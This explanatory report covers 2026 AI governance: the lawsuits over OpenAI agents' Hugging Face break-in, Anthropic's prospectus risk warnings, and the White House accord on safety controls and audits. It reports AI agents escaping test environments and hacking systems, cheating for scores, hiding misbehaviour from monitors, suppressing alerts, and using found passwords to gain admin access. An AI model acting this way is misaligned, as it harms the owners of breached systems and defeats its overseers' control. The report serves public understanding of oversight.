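METR has since described what a full investigation of such an incident should include. According to The Decoder, it would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower first investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

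The six-day visit was closer to the narrower kind. OpenAI itself analysed the causes in training. It blamed the agents' habit of cheating to get higher scores, their persistence at tasks that may have been impossible, their unauthorised communication, and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI has the most to gain of any company if people believe it has understood the problem.

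No American agency has the job for AI that the National Transportation Safety Board has for plane crashes. The board can investigate without an airline's invitation, and it decides for itself which weeks of maintenance records to read.

### Anthropic, Meta and the difficulty of counting

Anthropic reported four break-ins by Claude models, and Meta announced roughly similar activity. These disclosures were probably voluntary too, at least under SB 53, unless someone was hurt or a model deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

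OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents by November, according to California, compared with Anthropic's four. These totals are a poor basis for comparing the companies, because the number a company reports depends on how many agents it runs, how closely it monitors them and what it counts as an incident. One company might report an incident when an agent reaches a forbidden website and leaves, while another might call it a routine error. A company that installed better monitors would probably report more incidents the next month, even if its agents were behaving better.

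OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack has the advantage of a dated timeline and an outside report on the incident. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered a different subject, although Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Both companies volunteered documents, which European officials found insufficient.

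### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September, suing OpenAI's business and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids people to knowingly access a computer system without permission or cause someone else to do so. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data without permission and introducing harmful code. OpenAI's most obvious defence is that the agents acted without anyone at the company telling them to. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit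 Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

That removes one excuse, but LASST may still lose the case. It has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI can say that it didn't know about the attack until 19 July. LASST could answer that a team had seen agents reach the internet in May, but knowing that agents sometimes escape isn't the same as knowing that they are inside Hugging Face. The new law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST, so the court may have to decide whether the nonprofit can bring this claim.

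LASST has sued for a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST can't use SB 53 directly, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under it.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta can use SB 53, but he seems to have relied mainly on older, broader laws. His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena (a legally binding demand for information) on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the office was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November, Bonta sued the same two defendants as LASST in the same court.

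His first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices while developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as Boone quotes the complaint. The state can sue if OpenAI falsely promised customers that it tested models safely, even though OpenAI didn't have to make that promise.

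The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The California Attorney General argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Governments have traditionally used public nuisance claims against problems such as a factory leaking chemicals into a river. A court may be less sure that the claim covers a risk that comes from software tests and has so far done limited damage.

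Xinhua, the Associated Press and CyberScoop do not mention SB 53 in their reports on the complaint. The law could still be relevant, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. If OpenAI failed to follow its published safety framework, for example, California could use that breach to support its claim. Relying on the older laws spares Bonta from having to prove that the break-in fits one of SB 53's four kinds of incident.

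They carry much smaller individual penalties. California is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI was taking in that much about every four minutes. The sum would be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, reaching $2.5 billion per defendant for a million customers. California also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and obey court orders to stop the practices and remove the nuisance. For a company of this size, an order about how it tests models could matter more than the penalties.

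The argument about fault is likely to depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says that it had tested the environment and that the agents exploited flaws nobody had known about. Its admissions about the unused monitors and the warning in May make that defence harder to sustain.

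OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but if every lab had identified the problem before July, that would help California show that OpenAI should have expected it.

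The most important allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's description of the complaint. If the 27 are among the 80, more than 50 were undisclosed. Some may have been trivial, since "lost control" could cover anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to a break-in, but the public has no list of the incidents to check.

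California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is compatible with the figure of 80, since a company can admit to a number of incidents without handing over the details. Seven weeks after the September subpoena, the state was still complaining that it didn't have the full list, which suggests that legal compulsion works slowly.

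California used OpenAI's own publications, including its October report about agents that suppressed alerts, to argue that the company was unsafe. Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that candour increases legal risk. They could also conclude the opposite, because part of California's case is that OpenAI said too little and gave a misleading impression, and fuller disclosure would have weakened that part.

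By early December the case was three weeks old, and California had not yet proved any of its allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. Some of that material would probably become public at a trial, but a settlement could leave the list of incidents with the investigators.

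## Anthropic's stock market prospectus and the law on misleading statements

California had to subpoena OpenAI to learn about incidents the company had not made public. Anthropic faced a different kind of pressure in 2026, because it wanted to sell shares on the stock market. American law requires a company doing this to describe the main risks to investors in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. A warning about AI therefore carries more legal weight in a prospectus than in an essay.

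Anthropic (2026) sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, on 1 June. Outsiders could only guess at the wording in September, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered its own version of the warning about the end of civilisation. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. The most important later change on safety was the company's disclosure on 10 November, in a filing for the sale, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

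The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

### Who can sue over a prospectus

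SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. If a company worth $2 trillion had even a 1% chance of an accident that destroyed it, the expected loss would be:

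0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion

Most investors would want to know about that, so a disaster can be material even if it is unlikely.

The SEC's staff review a prospectus and can ask for changes, but they don't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC can sue a company over false statements, but much of the enforcement falls to investors.

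Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares from the offering can sue if the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares, among others. Investors don't have to prove that anyone lied. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they checked the statement with reasonable care, but this defense isn't available to the company.

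The law limits what investors can recover. Suppose someone paid $111.50 a share on the first day, and the price falls to $60 when it emerges that the prospectus concealed a serious incident. The investor has lost $51.50 a share but can claim at most $23, because losses are counted from the $83 offering price. If the price fell only to $90, the investor would get nothing under this law. Anthropic could reduce the damages further by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general drop in AI stocks. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which gets harder once employees and early investors sell theirs on the same exchange.

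A separate SEC rule against fraud covers what a company tells investors at other times, including in interviews and blog posts. Investors who sue under it must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that the rule's ban on misleading statements lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. A company that publishes nothing about an incident may therefore be safer from such a suit than one that publishes a flattering account of it.

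### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic used 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to describe risks, while SpaceX used 38 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's description of risks at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

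The best-known passage refers to concerns, inside and outside Anthropic, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes a warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic said this could happen because a system's goals differ from what people intended, because someone specified its objective badly, or because it acts to preserve itself.

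Claude models write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also warned that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because models were getting better at hiding their objectives.

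Anthropic also described the four break-ins by its models. In one, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

Anthropic warned that its own public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". This fear is reasonable, because a company that has predicted AI disasters for years can't easily argue in court that one was unforeseeable. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Even an accident at another company could hurt Anthropic by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

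### How the wording differs from Anthropic's other statements

Amodei wrote in his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that "humanity needs to wake up", though he thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. The equivalent sentence in the prospectus begins "Concerns have been raised" and gives no probability.

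| Subject | Prospectus and later filing | Anthropic's other statements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | People inside and outside the company have concerns | Amodei: 10% to 25% for AI in general; August risk report: "low" risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models |
| Safeguards | "Incomplete", and may fail | August risk report: only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe hidden misalignment |
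| Automated AI research | The company has met its threshold | System card from the day before: the newest model probably has not |

Amodei's estimate was about AI in general, while the rating in the risk report covers Anthropic's models as they were in the summer, so the two don't contradict each other. But an investor who read only the passage on existential risk would not learn that the chief executive puts the chance of human extinction at about one in six.

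The August report is also more useful for judging the danger, because Anthropic gives a rating there and explains its reasoning. The prospectus mostly lists things that could go wrong.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". They can both be right, because Anthropic wrote far more about risk than other companies do, but most of the 93 pages concern ordinary business problems such as competition and the cost of computing power.

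The two kinds of document also differ on how fast AI development should go. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. These positions are compatible if every company slows down together, but on his reading Anthropic has told investors to expect it to keep racing if the others don't slow down.

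### Why lawyers prefer broad warnings

Suppose a company told investors that its filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. If its own tests had found a rate of 95%, investors could prove the statement false. A warning that the filters "may fail" is almost impossible to disprove, and it covers failures nobody has thought of yet. If the company instead listed specific dangers in detail, investors could also argue that it hid any it left out.

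However, the SEC discourages broad warnings that could apply to any company, and courts may give vague ones little weight. A company can also face a lawsuit for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that the risks it had described earlier, which included possible privacy failures, had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' lawsuit over this go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million.

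Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from cases like this. The prospectus told investors that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" and gave details of the four break-ins. The company had already announced the break-ins, but the threat of lawsuits gave it a good reason not to present such events as hypothetical.

### What the prospectus leaves out

A prospectus exists to protect investors. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, investors who weren't warned of the risk may have a claim under securities law for the fall in the share price. The hospital would have to sue under some other law. Securities law also doesn't require a company to make its products safer, so a company can legally sell shares in a very dangerous business if it describes the danger properly.

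Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argued in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic had treated harms only as possible risks to itself. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the risks to everyone else. For example, the prospectus omits the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, which could affect many workers long before it affects Anthropic's share price.

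Anthropic has a duty to consider people other than its shareholders because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its public purpose and the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures on these subjects describe its efforts rather than their results.

Shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, but outsiders can't. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 2% would be $40 billion, so going public made suing far easier. Winning would still be hard, since the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

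Ordinary shareholders have little power to change the company by voting. A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors who will make up a majority of the board.

### Why OpenAI delayed its share sale

OpenAI has not yet had to write a public prospectus. In September Altman said recent events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He ruled out a 2026 listing and said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

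In *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, Dina (2026) had reported a different reason in June, that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Both reasons could be true, and the break-ins by OpenAI's own agents would have made the summer a bad time to sell shares anyway. The delay may make it easier for OpenAI to put safety ahead of profit, but it also leaves the public without an OpenAI equivalent of Anthropic's 93 pages that was written under the same threat of lawsuits. OpenAI's existing investors can still sue for fraud if it lies to them.

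### Broken promises as deception

Consumer protection law can apply to a company's promises to its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer regulator, can act against deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

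For example, the video-call company Zoom told customers from at least 2016 that its meetings had end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants can see or hear them. The FTC alleged in 2020 that Zoom kept encryption keys that could have given it access to meetings. No law had required Zoom to offer such encryption, but it had to tell the truth about what it offered. Zoom settled, agreeing to run a security programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years.

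Zoom paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deception of this kind. It can seek large penalties if a company breaks the resulting order. Facebook settled an FTC case about its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 over allegations that it had broken that settlement.

No court appears to have decided whether a company deceived the public by breaking a pledge on extreme AI risk. Such a case would be harder than Zoom's because Zoom described a feature of a product people were already using, whereas a promise to pause concerns what a company would do in a situation that may never arise. If the company openly withdraws the promise first, as Anthropic did, a regulator would probably have to show that the promise was misleading while it was in effect. Many pledges are also too vague to be clearly false.

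A company could also argue that its safety claims weren't material to customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of the company's safety framework, let alone chosen the product because of it. This defence would be weaker for Anthropic, which courts business customers by emphasising safety. California's SB 53 largely avoids the problem, because its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on what customers relied on.

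A stronger case would look more like Zoom's. If a company advertised that outside experts test every model for biological weapons risks before release, but had skipped the tests for its latest model, the claim would be specific, false and about a product on sale. A regulator would still need internal records or a whistleblower to discover this.

California's pending lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices is the closest test so far. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, California can win on this point by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, even if OpenAI believed them.

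## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

While California was investigating OpenAI, the federal government asked AI companies for another set of voluntary pledges. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after AI agents had carried out several break-ins over the summer. The companies promised to have outsiders check whether their safety controls work, which neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul pledge had required. They did not promise to tell the public or the government what the outsiders find.

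### The four layers

The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and apart from the signatures it takes up about a page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, goes through most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
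2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent that isn't supposed to have internet access. The first layer includes a monitor that raises an alarm if the agent gets online. The internal team checks that the monitor was switched on and that someone answered any alarms. Months later, the auditor picks a sample of past tests and searches their logs for unanswered alarms. The directors read both sets of findings and tell managers what to fix.

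OpenAI had left some of its best monitors off before the Hugging Face attack, so a second layer like this could have helped it in the summer.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, with one team checking another and a committee of directors above them. But government examiners can also demand to see a bank's internal reports, and the accord has no equivalent of these examiners.

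The accord leaves important terms undefined. It accepts either an evaluator, who usually tests what a model can do, or an auditor, who usually checks whether a company followed its procedures. Either must assess whether the controls work as intended, so testing a model's hacking skills wouldn't be enough. The accord is also unclear about how independent the directors on the committee must be. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who challenges him.

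The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. The text doesn't specify how often they will meet, whether they will publish the standards, or what happens if they disagree. If every company has to consent, the standards may be close to what the least careful of the six will accept.

The signers were cautious about legislation. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not anyone required them to. They did not promise to support any particular bill. Still, a company that has called these controls "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" will find it awkward to tell Congress later that they are unworkable.

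### Who signed and who didn't

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Sam Altman. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI because SpaceX now owns it.

Amazon and Microsoft are the most notable absences, since both signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul pledge. Both develop their own models and rent data centres to other developers. No company based outside the United States signed the accord.

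Microsoft stayed out of the voluntary accord but has since asked for compulsory rules, which is unusual for a company. Its December policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), argues that it is time to make government testing of the most advanced models before release "mandatory under the rule of law". It also calls for a discussion about putting the most dangerous capabilities off limits. Microsoft may have mixed motives, because the testing would apply "at the true frontier" and might fall mainly on companies whose models are ahead of its own.

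### What the companies owe, and to whom

The accord is more specific than most earlier pledges about what a company must do. An outsider could check whether Meta has an external auditor, but nobody could check whether Altman's principles have produced "an excellent life" for everyone. The accord is vaguer about how well the work must be done, so a company with a two-person internal team and an auditor who visits for one afternoon could claim to have all four layers.

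Every report the accord requires goes to the company's own directors. According to the accord, the four layers will give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, but the public can base that confidence only on knowing that the layers exist. By contrast, the 2023 commitments included a published report on each significant new model.

If an auditor found in 2027 that a company's monitors were off during a tenth of its riskiest tests, it would report this to the board committee, which is supposed to have the problem fixed. If the committee did nothing, the auditor could complain again or resign. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government, the company's customers or the other five signers, who might have the same problem.

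The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. A December Semafor article, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding", which is legally accurate.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a signer falsely claimed that an independent auditor had approved its controls, investors or a consumer protection agency might be able to sue. A company that says nothing about its audits is much less likely to be sued, so the accord's lack of a duty to publish also protects the signers.

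The reported text doesn't use the phrase "loss of control". Its closest wording refers to alignment and to models entering systems in unintended ways. That wording describes the summer's events fairly well, but it omits most of what would make such an event irreversible, such as a model copying itself elsewhere or people being unable to shut it down. A company's controls could still cover those dangers, since the listed areas are only examples. The European code, by contrast, names loss of control as a risk that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess.

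The accord contains no pledge to share benefits. The signers say they want to "build a positive future for the American people and the world", but they don't promise to share any money, products or influence.

### The December deadlines

The companies set no dates when they signed the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to five dates.

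| Deadline | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must be finished, and who may see the results |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who sets the minimum, and whether it is the same for all six companies |
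| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have little to measure the company against. The directors could review compliance on or before the day the standards are due, and almost certainly before anyone has finished an audit. A committee that meets in January can confirm that the company has hired people and written documents, but it can't yet know whether the controls work.

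The wording has also changed since September. Under the accord, the outside firm assesses whether the company's controls are operating as intended. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Read literally, that could mean monitoring the models rather than checking the company's controls. The difference may only be loose drafting, but an auditor's contract will have to specify which is meant.

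Only one of the five promises would clearly give the public something to read. Each company should announce by 31 December how it will put its controls in place, including those that keep models out of systems they aren't supposed to enter. If six announcements appear on time, outsiders can at least compare them.

None of the deadlines had passed by 6 December, but the signers' record on the Seoul deadline is a reasonable guide. By early 2025 five of the six had published a safety framework, while xAI had only a draft. Hiring an auditor in four weeks may be harder than publishing a framework, because few firms know how to audit frontier AI and six of the largest customers are looking at the same time. Even so, the companies will have auditors a year before Illinois begins to require annual audits in 2028.

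### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials who agreed the deadlines belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists as members the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar.

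The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. If the 120 days run from that meeting, the report is due by 12 February 2027. Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

At the same meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three kinds of AI risk. One is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That category is closer to loss of control than anything in the accord.

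The task force has been firmer in tone than the accord. Days before the meeting, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force then told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

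The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If companies use it, federal officials may learn about incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover, including break-ins that hurt nobody. But reporting would be voluntary, and it isn't clear what officials could do to a company that reports late. The public would also depend on officials to pass anything on.

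Some task force members have legal powers in their ordinary jobs. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball pointed out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. Five days later, Trump made the commission's chairman, Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders. Ferguson could in principle treat a false claim about the accord as an ordinary consumer protection case.

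### The voluntary review of new models

The accord gives the government no access to the models themselves, but Trump's separate executive order of June 2026 lets developers give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities for a 30-day review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government can't approve or block a release. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, or tests whose contents are secret, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

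Suppose a developer hands over a new model, and after two weeks government testers find that it can break into the control systems of power stations. The testers can warn the developer and help power companies prepare, but the order gives officials no way to stop the developer from releasing the model anyway. A developer that expects bad results can also skip the review, though it might not want to, because the government is a large customer and has many informal ways of showing its displeasure.

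The review and the accord would work better together if government testers and company auditors shared information, but the accord does not provide for this. The testers could tell a company's auditor which weaknesses to look for, and the auditor could tell the testers whether the company had fixed the weaknesses found earlier.

The public also doesn't know the detailed terms of the review. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the administration in September to publish them. The coalition argued that members of Congress need to see the framework because they are trying to write their own rules for frontier AI. It also argued that the public must be able to oversee both the government and the companies, and that a lack of accountability here would be inconsistent with democracy.

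The government has a good reason to keep its tests secret. A company could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and a hacker could learn which weaknesses most worry the authorities. But this does not justify withholding the terms of the review, because officials could publish them without revealing any test questions. They could say which agencies take part, how they choose models, whom they tell about a dangerous result and how many models they have reviewed. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the review is thorough or a formality.

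### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of self-policing point first to speed. The companies signed the accord in a day and had a timetable within ten weeks, while Congress is at an impasse. A House task force published a report on AI in December 2024. Less than two years later, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said its principles and legislative ideas had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology and a lack of consensus. A statute written around today's models could also become obsolete and be much harder to correct.

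They also argue that the companies know their own models best. Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to get into the models because "they're very complex". The small size of the European unit that evaluates models suggests this argument has some merit. But the document Trump signed that same day requires each company to bring in an outside auditor. If outsiders can't understand the models, the third layer is useless. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue instead that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

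The third reason is competition with China. The argument is that if American companies had to wait for a regulator's approval, Chinese companies would catch up, and the most powerful AI might then belong to a country with less concern for safety or freedom. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, told reporters after the White House meeting that the companies should "win safely". Competition with China is a much stronger objection to rules that could delay a release for months than to making the accord's promises compulsory, because an auditor can read last month's logs while the company trains its next model.

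Huang went further and said that innovation and safety do not conflict. If that were always true, companies would need neither a law nor an accord, because they would make their models safe in order to sell them. The difficult cases arise when a safety check delays a company but not its rivals.

Two supporters of the accord, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called it a start. Basu contrasts Amodei's remark with the response of Sacks, who treated the job as done and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, considered the accord a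 positive step in many ways but found that it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics think the companies' incentives are the problem. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, said the only way to reduce the harm was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and changing the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. In his view, the companies make those decisions and the public suffers the harm. An internal auditor can tell a company that it is taking too much risk with other people's computers, but the company still decides how much weight to give that risk.

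The New York Times published evidence for this view on the day of the signing. According to Duball, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, but executives who wanted faster testing did not add the security checks. OpenAI therefore had people with the expertise that Trump described, but they lacked the authority to make managers listen. The accord addresses this by requiring companies to "empower" an internal team and giving the board direct access to it, but it can't make directors side with the team when a rival is about to release a better model.

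*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Team Human's supporters would presumably find the accord inadequate even if every company fully complied, because a well-audited company can still build AI that nobody knows how to control.

### What happened in the chemical industry

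Both sides are predicting how companies will behave when they regulate themselves, which other industries have already tried. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is probably the most closely studied case. It began in Canada in 1985, a few months after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership.

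The parallel with AI is fairly close. A disaster at one company had damaged the reputation of the whole industry, and companies hoped to win back public trust and avoid harsher laws. Members signed a list of principles and adopted codes of practice for such things as preventing pollution and accidents. In its early years, the programme did not require outside checks that they had done so, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

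Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed about 1,500 chemical companies, with more than 3,600 plants, from 1987 to 1996. Using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, they weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared members with non-members of similar size in the same line of business. They found no evidence that members cleaned up faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly.

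This comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join. If the dirtiest companies joined to improve their image, they might have done badly even without the programme. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address this by using the pollution-related characteristics of other companies to predict who would join, so that a company's own reasons for joining would distort the result less. Their sample covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001.

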